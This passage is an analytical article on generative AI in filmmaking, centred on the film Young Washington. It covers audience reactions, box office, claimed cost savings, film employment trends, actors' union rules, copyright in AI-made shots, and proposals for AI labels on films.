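These scores show that whatever AI was in the film did not ruin it for most of the people who went. They don't measure how many people skipped the film because of the AI, since only people who went could fill in a card. The audience also leaned towards people who already liked Angel's films, and patriotic and religious films often get high grades from the audiences they aim for.

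### What people think of AI in films

Surveys reach people who did not go to see the film, but the results depend heavily on the question. Hannan cites a British YouGov poll in which 48% said it was acceptable for filmmakers to use AI and 39% said it was not. He also cites an iHeartMedia study in which 75% did not want AI in their media.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. "Media" covers news, music and radio presenters as well as films, and people may object to an AI newsreader but not to an AI-generated cloud in a film. People can also accept something without wanting it. iHeartMedia, a radio and podcast company, employs human presenters, so it benefits from the finding that people prefer them.

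The YouGov poll is more useful here because it also asked about specific uses of AI. Majorities accepted AI for visual effects and for dubbing films into other languages. Far fewer accepted it for generating new characters and footage or for replacing actors and other creative workers. More people agreed than disagreed that films using AI should be ineligible for major awards.

Most of what Erwin described would fall on the acceptable side of that line. Cannon smoke and a wider river are clearly visual effects. Using AI to dress two employees as British soldiers is a harder case, because some people would see an effect and others would see lost work for extras and costume makers. Their answer might depend on which description they heard first.

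The poll also doesn't show whether people act on their opinions. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is unacceptable and still take the family to see the film on the Fourth of July weekend. Some people do act on their objections. The viewer who posted the credits told others not to watch the film, and an opinion writer in Xtra wrote that knowing about AI-made imagery "makes me not want to engage with it". But both felt strongly enough to write about it, so their responses are weak evidence of how common the reaction is.

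Whether viewers have heard of generative AI probably matters as much as what they think of it. Hannan suggests that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* escaped criticism for its AI tools partly because it came out before most people had heard of generative AI. By June 2026, using AI for a few train windows could lead to calls to boycott a film.

### The box office

*Young Washington* made $7.6 million on its first day and $19.4 million in its opening weekend, finishing third behind *Minions & Monsters* and *Toy Story 5*. The weekend total was nearly 30% above a forecast of about $15 million published on June 30, and roughly matched the forecast of about $20 million that Piwoński reported. By November the film had made about $47 million, or 2.4 times its opening weekend, which is fairly ordinary for a summer release.

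The takings can't show whether the public cared about the AI, because nobody knows what the same film would have earned without it. If the AI put off one in twenty of the people who would otherwise have gone, the film would have opened to about $20.4 million without it, instead of $19.4 million. That $1 million loss is much smaller than the gap between the two forecasts, so nobody could detect it from the figures.

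AI could also have increased box office revenue. If it let the filmmakers afford bigger battles and wider landscapes, and those looked good in the trailer, it may have sold more tickets than the controversy lost. The total would combine both effects, so it couldn't be used to measure either one.

Other factors could also have affected ticket sales. The film opened on the eve of the country's 250th anniversary, and Seitz noted that it had the subject of the founding fathers "all to itself". Angel also had a loyal audience and had sold 109,000 tickets, worth about $1.3 million at ordinary prices, before the first reported complaint about AI, so the controversy could not have influenced those purchases.

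The totals may not measure attendance well. Seitz explains that the gift tickets Angel promotes over the credits count towards the takings even if the recipient never turns up. A supporter who buys ten gift tickets adds as much to the box office as ten people who each buy a ticket to see the film.

To test properly whether the use of AI mattered to viewers, researchers could show the trailer to two large groups chosen at random, tell only one group that the film used AI in about 100 shots, and compare how many people in each group bought a ticket.

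## What did AI save, and what does it mean for film workers?

Erwin told Variety that AI made scenes like the river crossing "safer and more affordable", but he did not say by how much in the remarks D'Silva reported. The only public cost figure for *Young Washington* is the total of $20 million, with no separate budget for the AI shots, so any estimate of the saving rests on assumptions.

Suppose the six people on the AI crew each cost $10,000 a month and worked on the film for eight months. Their wages would total $480,000, or $4,800 per AI shot, not counting software, computing and any conventional finishing work. Erwin has claimed that AI can cut a production's cost to less than 30% of the usual figure. If $480,000 were 30% of the conventional cost, the same shots would have cost $1.6 million without AI. The saving would be about $1.1 million, or less than 6% of the film's budget.

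The true figure could easily be double or half that. Either way, the AI shots can only be a small part of how Erwin kept the budget so low. Modest salaries and a short shoot could have mattered more.

The safety claim is weaker than the cost claim, because the pool, not AI, kept the actors safe. AI made the scene safer only if Erwin would otherwise have filmed on a real winter river, and a producer or insurer would be very unlikely to let the lead actor fall into one.

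### Compared with what?

A saving is the difference between what a filmmaker spent and what he would have spent otherwise. For the river crossing, the alternative could have been the same wide river made with conventional VFX, a smaller scene filmed close to the actors, or no crossing at all. The table uses invented prices to show how much the saving depends on the alternative. In this example, the pool and the filming cost $200,000 and the AI work cost another $100,000, for a total of $300,000.

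| Without AI, Erwin would have made | Cost of that version | Effect of AI on cost | Effect of AI on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same river with conventional VFX | $550,000 | Saves $250,000 | Effects artists lose work, and AI artists gain less than they lose |
| A smaller scene in the same pool | $200,000 | Adds $100,000 | AI artists gain work, and nobody loses any |
| No crossing | $0 | Adds $300,000 | AI artists, pool builders and safety crew all gain work |

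So the same AI work can save money and eliminate jobs, or cost money and create jobs, depending on what it is compared with. A director who talks about savings is comparing his film with the first row. If he says the scene would not have existed without AI, he is comparing it with the last row, and both claims can't be true of the same scene.

The effect on film workers also depends on where the savings go. If the producers saved $250,000 on the river and spent it on two more days of shooting, camera operators and caterers would gain some of the work that effects artists lost, but nobody on the crew would gain if the investors kept the money.

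Without AI, *Young Washington* would most likely have had a smaller crossing scene. The crossing is one of the best-known events of Washington's youth, so Erwin would probably have kept it even if he could not afford a wide river. If so, AI made the film slightly more expensive and gave him a bigger river. That is closer to his remark about wanting "a bigger canvas" than to the word "affordable".

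The answer may be different for other shots. Without AI, Erwin would almost certainly have paid a conventional effects artist to add the cannon fire, so AI probably did replace someone's work there. A proper estimate would consider what would have happened without AI for each of the 100 or so shots, and compare the AI bills, including charges for rejected versions, with an effects company's bid for the same work. Producers routinely ask for such bids, so some may exist for this film.

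### *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*

The producers of *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, Doug Liman's thriller about the unknown inventor of the cryptocurrency, claim a much bigger saving. They put its budget at $70 million and say it would have cost more than $300 million without AI, according to *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck* by TheWrap, whose reporter visited the set in March 2026. The film had not come out by the end of August, when *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* (Loving, 2026) called it just *Bitcoin*.

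Liman shot his film in 20 days in a former car showroom in West London. The crew wrapped the room in grey screens and lit it evenly from above. Carpenters built stand-ins for stairs and platforms, and the actors wore real costumes. AI adds the locations and the lighting during 30 weeks of post-production. The producers describe the film as "fully-generated", which is misleading, since they also say that AI will not alter the performances.

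The $300 million figure comes from Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers. He said the script has about 200 locations, including Antarctica, Antigua and Las Vegas, and that his team had budgeted for doing it "practically". Gizmodo's *Hollywood's First Big Budget AI-Generated Movie Is About Bitcoin, of Course* took "practically" to mean filming at every location and pointed out that the producers didn't have to do that. Films have long used one place to stand in for another, as when John Carpenter shot much of *Escape from New York* in St. Louis.

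Kavanaugh himself called the $300 million version "obviously unproducible". If nobody would have made it, the $230 million difference is not a real saving. A fair comparison would be with a version that a sensible producer might have financed, with fewer locations, some studio sets and conventional backgrounds. If that version cost $90 million, AI saved $20 million, but if it cost $60 million, AI made the film $10 million more expensive. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* likened the method to the LED stages that Disney already uses, and using such a stage would be another reasonable comparison.

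The employment figures are more useful because they are for a film that was actually made. The producers reported 107 cast members, 100 crew on the shoot, 54 crew elsewhere and a planned 55 AI artists. TheWrap calls the crew numbers "fairly on par for an independent feature". But most independent features cost far less than $70 million, and TheWrap notes that a major blockbuster can employ thousands.

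Headcounts also don't show how long people work. At five days a week, 100 people on a 20-day shoot provide 400 weeks of work. If all 55 AI artists stay for the full 30 weeks, they provide 1,650 weeks, about four times as much. This comparison leaves out the shoot crew's preparation time, but it shows how much work the method moves from the set to the computer.

The film did not have the usual lighting department. On an ordinary film, the cinematographer decides how a scene should look, and a team of electricians and riggers places the lamps. Here the cinematographer, Henry Braham, still had a job, but he lit each scene in the AI program and did not need that team. Garrett Grant, an executive producer, told TheWrap that the company wanted to make sure "every crew member is sustained and accounted for". That may be true of the people it hired, but it does not cover the lighting crew it no longer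 needed.

### What has happened to jobs

Film employment has fallen sharply in California and more gently in some other places, but the available counts measure different groups of workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month about how many people are on their payrolls. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) tracks creative jobs in California, and Hannan gives a figure for production jobs in Los Angeles. The trade news site IBC reports the results of the 2025 *Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas*, which cover effects artists.

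| Group of workers | Period | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US film and video production | May to December 2024 | −10.4% |
| US film and video production | May to December 2025 | −3.5% |
| California film, TV and sound | Late 2022 to 2025 | −29.6% |
| Los Angeles production | October 2022 to February 2026 | More than −35% |
| VFX and animation, worldwide | 12 months to mid-2025 | +1% |
| VFX and animation, London | 12 months to mid-2025 | −5.1% |

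The timing is the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of these losses. California's decline began in late 2022, when video generators were useless for cinema. Nationally, jobs fell about three times as fast in the last seven months of 2024 as in the same months of 2025, when the tools were much better. If AI had been the main cause, the losses should have sped up. Otis College concludes that California's creative economy is shrinking, "But Not Because of AI".

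The monthly data are noisy, though. The national count jumped to 200,200 in January 2026, then dropped to a preliminary 185,200 in February. Compared with a year earlier, it was up 1.8% in January and down 6.1% in February. The figures also omit independent post-production companies, which the Bureau classes separately, and freelancers who are not on a payroll, so they are a poor guide to what is happening to the artists most exposed to AI.

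Reduced production better explains much of the decline. The writers' and actors' strikes halted most American filming for months in 2023, and work has not fully recovered. In Britain, crew unemployment rose as the number of film and television releases fell by 13%, according to Screen Global Production's *UK crew unemployment rose as volume of film and TV releases fell* (2026). When studios make fewer films, everyone from drivers to compositors has less work, whether or not the studios use AI.

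Company failures have also cut jobs. The Technicolor group collapsed in February 2025 and closed two well-known effects houses, The Mill and MPC. Jellyfish Pictures shut a month later. IBC puts the British losses from these closures at around 500 jobs. London's effects and animation workforce fell 5.1% to 10,564, a loss of about 570 workers, and the closures could account for nearly all of them. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) lists Technicolor's collapse, the pandemic and the strikes among the industry's recent troubles.

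The trade journalist Adrian Pennington suspects that AI contributed to Technicolor's failure. But he also describes an industry that for years had "wafer-thin margins" and clients who demanded last-minute changes. A company in that position can fail after a few cancelled projects.

Some work has also moved abroad. Studios have long relied on India and other countries with lower wages for rotoscoping, the slow job of tracing people and objects to separate them from the background. This can explain job losses in one city without a fall in worldwide employment. It can't explain all the losses, because India's VFX business also shrank, by 14% in 2024, according to a consultancy report cited in AnimationXpress' *Indian VFX industry in 2025*. That figure measures revenue, so jobs may have fallen by less.

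None of this rules out an effect from AI, especially since 2025. Los Angeles County's film and sound companies lost another 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, according to state figures quoted by People Matters, a human resources publication. The same article reports claims from people in the business that AI is replacing "entire layers of production work", including storyboarding and clean-up, and that some animators have cut costs by up to 90%. The state figures can't confirm these claims because they don't record why the jobs were lost.

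Interviews can get closer to the cause, but they cover far fewer people. *The Limits of Disruption* (2026), by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews with twelve VFX practitioners and an analysis of 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. It concludes that public debate often overstates how much AI replaces creative workers or produces finished images, and that AI was valuable mainly for developing ideas and visualising them quickly. Twelve people can't represent an industry, and the articles predate the versions of Luma's tools that Erwin's crew could have used. *Young Washington*, with about 100 finished AI shots from a handful of artists, suggests that this conclusion is already becoming outdated.

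The British report covered by Screen Global Production gave a gloomier forecast. It estimated that AI could affect 80% of production roles by 2028, with animation, post-production and VFX most at risk and stunts and technical roles among the least affected. "Affect" includes making a job faster or different, so the figure is not a forecast of 80% job losses. Liman's film had no lighting department, which suggests that some technical roles are less safe than the report assumed.

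### Does AI assist film workers or replace them?

Erwin argues that high costs threaten more jobs than AI does. He told the Miami Herald that if productions become cheap enough for studios to approve, "you can employ more people in aggregate", and he called the tools an "antidote" to job losses. *Moses* partly supports his argument, since Amazon approved a series that Erwin says would not otherwise exist.

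Across the industry, though, if productions cost 30% of what they used to, studios must make 3.3 times as many to spend the same amount, and audiences do not have three times as much free time to watch them. If studios make only twice as many, spending falls by 40%, and total pay would fall by about as much unless wages took a larger share. The first films to use a cheap method are also the most likely to be ones that would not otherwise have been made. Once studios that can afford conventional effects adopt it too, more of the AI shots will replace work that they would have paid for.

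Erwin also hopes to bring back some production jobs that studios sent abroad. This is plausible for Los Angeles, where an AI artist might do in an afternoon what a team overseas did in a week, but the overseas team would lose that work.

Supporters also argue that AI gives small productions the scale of large ones. Lawrence Grey, another producer of Liman's film, calls AI "a tool to democratize filmmaking". *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (Dunn, 2026) quotes an interview in which George Lucas makes a similar point more bluntly, saying that AI makes it "much easier for us to make movies" and that "there's nothing you can do about it." *Young Washington* is a better example than Liman's film, because few people would call the latter's $70 million budget small.

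However, cheap images solve only part of a small filmmaker's problem. *Young Washington* also needed Angel's distribution and loyal audience. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker who founded the Credo 23 festival, doubts that films' problem is a lack of technology. In Film Threat's *Justine Bateman Says AI Isn't Filmmaking as Credo 23 Film Festival Returns* (2026), she blames studios that stopped caring about originality, mentorship and creative risk years before AI arrived.

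Mentorship is also central to the argument over entry-level work. Netflix bought Ben Affleck's AI company, InterPositive, for around $600 million. Affleck says its tools handle the "logistical, difficult stuff" that gets in the way of creative work, Fortune (2026) reported. Many artists would be glad to stop tracing strands of hair. Hannan adds that faster work shortens productions and lowers their cost, which benefits filmmakers and audiences.

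But the tedious jobs are often the ones that beginners get. Someone who spends a year on rotoscoping learns how shots fit together and meets the people who may later offer better work. Fortune links young people's hostility to AI partly to the fear that employers now see entry-level work as "inefficiency". New jobs for AI artists could replace this way into the industry if beginners can get them. Nobody has reported how much experience the artists on *Young Washington* or Liman's film had, so it is unclear whether these jobs go to beginners or to people who already have careers.

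Pay could fall even for artists who keep their jobs. Effects companies usually bid a fixed price for work. If AI halves the hours a shot takes, the first company to use it can make a larger profit, but clients will expect a lower price once its rivals have the same tools. With margins as thin as Pennington describes and a workforce largely without unions, artists have little power to keep a share of the gain, though those with rare AI skills might earn more for a while. This prediction is based on how the business works, because the employment counts above do not measure wages.

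IATSE, the union that represents many American film crews, published principles in 2023 that accept AI as a tool for its members so long as they do not lose jobs because of it, according to Hannan. The union and the producers could disagree about whether Liman's film meets that condition, because the answer depends on what the film is compared with. It would be hard to reconcile with the condition if the alternative was an ordinary $70 million production with electricians, but it created several hundred jobs if the alternative was no film at all.

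People also disagree about the quality of the work. Hannan reports that crew members fear a loss of authenticity, and The A.V. Club expects the backgrounds in Liman's film to be more generic than the ones that artists design for LED stages. Oliver Scholl, the film's production designer, says his team made drawings and 3D models as usual and gave those to the AI, which he considers much more specific than typing a prompt. His account of where the designs came from is convincing, but viewers will need to see the finished images to judge whether the detail survived. Christopher Nolan calls young people's habit of dismissing AI videos as "slop" "a very healthy skepticism".

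Casey Affleck, the film's star, found that the empty set helped him perform. He compared it to a Broadway play because everyone could concentrate on the acting. Gal Gadot was more wary. She told an interviewer that she did not want AI used in her performance at all, and that she took part partly because she feared being left behind.

Most of these filmmakers would not replace actors with AI. *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026) reports that Eliza McNitt, a director who works with AI, said at an industry conference that the tools help her explain her ideas to her crew but that the people on screen should be human. Erwin says he would leave the industry if he could not work with actors. Paul Schrader, the writer of *Taxi Driver*, however, plans to make *Three Guns at Dawn* entirely with AI-generated characters. His answer to worries about employment is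 "Those jobs are gone, babe," according to the headline of The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With* (2026).

Erwin's rule about actors protects those whose names sell tickets much better than it protects anyone else. It did not stop him from filling a palace in *Moses* with hundreds of AI-generated extras, and because it is about faces, it does not protect crew members such as electricians.

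## What must filmmakers disclose, and who owns AI-made shots?

The credits of *Young Washington* named the AI crew but did not explain what they had done. Erwin gave details to Variety, and the full interview, which Hiru News republished, is more specific than other outlets' summaries. Variety lists "some AI-generated establishing shots" among the uses, so AI probably made most or all of the image in a few of the roughly 100 shots. The interview also confirms that AI put the two employees on horseback as well as in uniform, for a scene that Erwin had not managed to film during the main shoot. He filled out the crowds in wide shots by duplicating real extras with conventional VFX.

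Erwin said he had earned the cast's trust by "communicating in a transparent, honest way" about the tools. He thinks most actors love the tools after a demonstration, but said someone would have to ask them, and Variety doesn't quote any of the actors.

Other directors have disclosed much less. In *'Animals': Ben Affleck Says He Used AI "For Lots Of Things"*, Booth (2026) reported in October that Affleck admitted using AI on his new film but would not say what for. Affleck considered the film a good example of ethical use because "it's a very human movie". Like Erwin, he has founded an AI filmmaking company, so a commercial interest in the tools doesn't guarantee that a director will explain in detail how he used them.

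Erwin's public disclosures went beyond the AI terms of the American actors' contract, which require notice to performers and their union but not to audiences. Some US states have laws on synthetic performers and AI labelling. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers labelling and sets a lighter duty for evidently artistic works. A law about synthetic performers would not cover a river widened with AI, but a general duty to label AI images could.

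### What actors can refuse

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, negotiates its main film and television contract with an association of studios and streaming companies. The pay rises in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) began on November 9, 2023, and that agreement was still in force when Erwin shot the film. Its successor took effect on July 1, 2026, two days before the release. If *Young Washington* was a union production, the artists made its AI shots under the 2023 agreement.

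Those rules protect performers, so they apply to a changed landscape only if the change also alters an actor's performance. A producer generally needs an actor's consent to alter a performance digitally, and must first give a "reasonably specific description" of the change. But SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide to the 2023 contract, lists exceptions for post-production changes, including those involving wardrobe, cosmetics, continuity and added visual effects. According to Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, a producer also doesn't need consent if the altered performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed, and/or recorded".

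Under these exceptions, a producer could give a hired actor a digital red coat or widen the river around him without asking. Putting him on a horse is harder to classify, because it changes what his body does as well as what he wears. It might still be allowed if the script had him riding. (The two men in Erwin's scene worked for his company, so the contract may not have covered them at all.)

"Cosmetics" is similarly vague. It clearly covers hiding a blemish, but may or may not include taking decades off an actor's face. AI made Ben Kingsley look younger in *Moses*, and the guide does not specify how much younger an actor can look before the change needs consent.

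The rules are stricter for a digital replica, which is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness. To use one in material the actor never performed, a producer needs consent for that specific use and usually has to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. Producers also can't use replicas in place of the extras that the contract covers. GreenSlate's *2026 SAG-AFTRA Basic & TV MOA* (2026) gives that number as 85 a day for cinema films. A battle with 300 soldiers would then need 85 hired extras before replicas could supply the other 215.

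### What changed in 2026

Members ratified the new agreement on June 5 with 91.42% of votes in favour. Turnout was only 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it.

Several of the new terms close gaps created by better tools. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that producers can now make a replica from the footage they shot for the film, without scanning the actor. These replicas now get the same protection as those made from scans. "Scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer can't rewrite the scene afterwards and call the change scripted.

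The agreement also requires producers to get an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the actor into another language, which they could previously do without consent. This change applies to films that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027. Producers also can't use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

None of these changes would have affected the river, the cannon fire or a generated view of a fort. The main new restrictions on fully generated images concern "Synthetics". These are AI-made characters who seem to be real performers but are not recognisable as any particular person and have no human voice actor. A few tiny figures on the walls of a generated fort would hardly give the "clear impression" of a performer that the definition requires.

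Producers must notify the union and bargain before using a Synthetic, and they have agreed not to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the contract does not define that phrase, but the contract requires the Synthetic to be compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why a replica of a paid stunt performer could not be used instead.

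SAG-AFTRA had been expected to make a simpler demand, that studios pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Under the system the two sides agreed on instead, an arbitrator can award damages higher than what a human actor would have been paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and argues that the "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". That is plausible for a production with a stage booked, since a month's delay could cost more than hiring an actor, but less convincing for a character added in post-production, when the producer may have months to spare.

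The Writers Guild of America also added AI rules to its recent contract, according to *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026). Erwin described using AI only for pictures, and *Young Washington* credits three human writers, so these rules probably had little bearing on its AI shots.

### The Academy Awards

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, limits its acting prizes to roles that humans demonstrably performed, Hannan reported in June 2026. It will also scrutinise how filmmakers used generative AI and how much of a film humans authored. William Franklyn-Miller's performance as Washington should pass the acting test, because the AI uses that Erwin described did not alter the leading actors' performances. Hannan mentions no limit on the number of AI shots.

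The rule gives filmmakers who hope for an Oscar a reason to keep records of human work. An earlier article in the same Duke University series calls the rule a meaningful step for prestige films and recommends wider adoption. Most films have no realistic chance of an Oscar, so their producers have little to lose by ignoring it.

### Who owns an AI-augmented shot?

In the United States, who owns an AI-made shot depends on how much of it a human created. According to Khattak, Cohen and Taylor, the US Copyright Office reaffirmed in a January 2025 statement that copyright requires human authorship. A group of filmmakers and technologists led by the producer Kathleen Kennedy later published extracts from the Office's guidance, which Rushfield (2026) reproduced in full in *First Look*. The guidance consists of interpretations and recommendations, so a court could disagree with it.

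According to the extracts, copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, and with current tools "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control" to make the user an author. But copyright can protect human work that remains visible in an AI-assisted picture, a person's original changes to AI output, and their selection and arrangement of human and AI material. A larger human work keeps its copyright if it includes AI material.

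In the river crossing, the actors, raft and water that were filmed are ordinary camera footage, so copyright protects them as it would in any film. The generated part of the river might have no protection if an artist only typed a request for more ice and accepted the result. If the artist drew the shoreline, painted out some of the ice and fitted the rest around the actors, copyright could protect those contributions.

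Either way, anyone who copied the finished shot would also copy the protected footage. To avoid infringing, they would have to cut out the actors and the pool and keep only the unprotected parts of the river, which few people would want.

A wholly generated establishing shot has much weaker copyright protection. If an artist asks for "a wooden fort in a forest at dawn, 1754" and puts the result into the film unchanged, the shot by itself would probably have no copyright. A documentary maker could copy it for a programme about Fort Necessity, and Wonder Project might have no claim for the picture, though it could still have one for any music copied with it.

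The film would lose little copyright protection. Ten such shots of five seconds each would total 50 seconds, or about 0.7% of a two-hour film. The rest of the footage, the script and the arrangement of the shots would still be protected, so nobody could freely copy the whole of *Young Washington*. The problem is far more serious for a fully generated film like *Hell Grind*, whose makers would have to rely on copyright in the human contributions, such as the script, the editing and any substantial changes to the generated pictures.

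Many shots in *Young Washington* probably fall between these two cases because they started from filmed footage. If an artist set Luma's slider near "Adhere", copyright could protect the footage that remained visible. Near "Reimagine", the artist would have a weaker claim to the details of the picture. The Office wants each case judged separately, so no slider setting marks where copyright ends.

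Choosing the best of several versions doesn't solve the problem either. It took judgement to choose a Red Sea for *Moses*, but the model may still have determined the shape of every wave. An artist who fixes many frames of a clip has a stronger claim to have controlled the result. The Office limited its view of prompts to current, generally available technology, so that view could change as tools give artists finer control.

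Producers therefore have a practical reason to keep drafts, masks and reference art. These could show which decisions a person made if a dispute arises years later. Project Nara's records of where material came from could also help.

### Training data and the studios' lawsuits

Even if a production owns its edits to an AI-made shot, it can still face questions about the model that generated the rest. Film studios are suing AI companies, including the image generator Midjourney, over training data. On the day *Young Washington* opened, a Hiru News headline reported that Midjourney was demanding that the studios reveal their own use of AI. The company presumably hopes to show that the studios benefit from the kind of technology they object to. If the demand succeeds, the lawsuit could reveal uncredited uses of AI, though Midjourney's lawyers might see them long before the public does.

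Erwin's team used Midjourney on the first season of *House of David*. He did not name it among the tools for *Young Washington*, but the platforms he did name can draw on several companies' models, so his list doesn't show which models made the shots or what data they were trained on.

The clearest risk for a finished film is an image that closely resembles someone else's protected work. Cannon smoke and river ice are unlikely to cause that problem because they look much the same in any film. A generated costume or building could be riskier if it reproduced a distinctive design from another production. A series or sequel also faces the risk that a court makes an AI company withdraw a model, in which case artists might be unable to match earlier shots made with it.

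Under the 2026 actors' agreement, a producer that licenses performances to train a generative AI system must notify SAG-AFTRA afterwards and discuss the licence if the union asks. According to the Association of Talent Agents, this rule applies only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the producer is compensated, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains a private model on its own library therefore seems to fall outside the rule. The union can request a discussion but cannot block the licence, and actors may or may not get a share of the money.

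Duke University's article adds that crew members' intellectual property rights may help keep their work out of training data but don't protect them from being replaced by AI. For example, a set designer could stop a company from copying her drawings and still lose her next job to a model trained on other people's drawings.

### The Kennedy group's three categories

Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private meetings about AI in November 2023, soon after the writers' and actors' strikes. Filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technology companies took part. Rushfield, who attended the meetings, published the group's first public proposal on August 20, 2026. It starts from the premise that the term "AI" is too broad, since it now covers everything from noise reduction to a synthetic performance.

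The proposal sorts AI in finished footage into three categories:

- **Utility Techniques and Embedded AI** covers jobs that generally have a correct answer, such as removing noise, tracing an actor's outline or erasing a wire. The group considers the results generally copyrightable.
- **Human Generative Workflows** are processes in which artists use generative models but control the result in detail, often with custom models trained on their own art. The group labels these copyrightable too.
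- **Machine Generative** material comes from prompts alone and replaces human creative work. The group considers it not copyrightable, or likely not.

The group's main example of a Human Generative Workflow is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by Connie He. Her team painted concept art by hand, trained small models on it, and supplied rough animation for the models to follow. When a result was wrong, the artists painted over it and trained the model again. The group considers every frame human-authored, although models generated them all.

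About 45 people worked on those six minutes. Erwin's 100 or so AI shots would run about as long if they averaged four seconds each, and he had only about half a dozen AI specialists. The comparison is rough, because an animated short also needs writers and designers, and Erwin's artists started from filmed footage in many shots. But a small team working quickly with ready-made tools might not meet the standard of control set by the group's example.

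The table applies the three sets of rules to Erwin's shots. It assumes that the actors' contract covered everyone on screen.

| What AI did | Actor's consent, 2023 contract | Copyright in what AI added | Kennedy group's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened the river | Not needed | Depends on the artist's control | Human Generative, if the artist controlled the details |
| Added cannon fire | Not needed | Depends on the artist's control | Human Generative, if the artist controlled the details |
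| Put two men in uniform and on horses | Not needed for the uniforms, unclear for the horses | Depends on the artist's control | Human Generative, if the artist controlled the details |
| Generated an establishing shot | No actor to ask | Doubtful if made only from prompts | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because of how the group defines its categories. It describes Machine Generative material as likenesses, voices, performances or stories that substitute for human work. A forest view generated from a prompt fits the rest of that description but is none of those four things. This gap is significant because landscapes are among the things filmmakers are most likely to generate with AI.

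The group also labels the whole middle category "Copyrightable", which overstates how settled the law is. In extracts included in the same document, the Copyright Office calls for case-by-case analysis. Even when artists lead the workflow, the model can determine most of the visible detail in a shot.

Some participants had a stake in how the categories were defined. Google's vice-president for technology and society took part, and Google DeepMind's engineers helped make *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Studios also benefit from a category that permits generative AI and promises ownership of the results. These interests don't make the distinction wrong. The group says it is leaving training data, licensing, consent and job losses for separate discussions. Magpie calls the approach sensible but doubts that filmmakers will decide, and expects any clarity to come from the courts.

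### Should films carry an AI label?

Hannan proposes that the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, add an AI rating to its existing age ratings. A film that used AI only for repetitive tasks would get a lower rating than one that used it to generate whole images or sequences. Audiences could then avoid films that made them uncomfortable, and awards bodies could use the same ratings.

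A label that recorded what AI did could also help filmmakers. Erwin could use it to answer critics who mistook conventional VFX for AI, and effects artists would get credit for their own work.

However, a simple scale can work badly for a film like *Young Washington*. If AI generated some of its establishing shots entirely, the film could land in the same top tier as *Hell Grind*, even though most of its shots contain no generative AI. Counting shots would separate the two films but ignore how much AI contributed to each shot.

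Separating AI from other effects is just as difficult. The 2023 actors' contract defines generative AI as technology that learns patterns from data and produces content from them, but excludes "traditional AI" built for specific functions, such as CGI and VFX. The face-replacement models in *Shang-Chi* seem to fit both the definition and the exclusion, because they produced new pictures but did only one effects job. The Kennedy group instead draws the line by how much control the artist had, which an outsider can't judge from the finished picture.

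Some filmmakers use a simpler label. The 2024 horror film *Heretic* ended with the statement "No generative AI was used in the making of this film." The series *Pluribus* closed with "This show was made by humans." Such labels are easy to understand but hard to guarantee. An effects-heavy film may employ a dozen outside companies, and the statement could be false without the director knowing if one artist used a new AI feature to fill a gap in a background.

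A short description in the credits would avoid most of these problems. For *Young Washington*, it could read: "Generative AI extended landscapes and water, added cannon fire, changed two performers' clothing and generated some establishing shots." Viewers who object only to artificial actors could see that there were none, and those who object to any AI would know to skip the film. The note wouldn't require an agreed scale, and the production already has the information. It would also have to appear on the film's website or ticket page so that viewers could read it before paying.

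The weakness of any voluntary label is that the most open filmmakers get most of the criticism. Erwin gave a number and examples, and people criticised him for them. Affleck gave neither, so nobody can object to a particular shot in *Animals*. A compulsory label would treat them equally, but someone would have to check it against the effects companies' files, which is much more work than watching a film to check for swearing.
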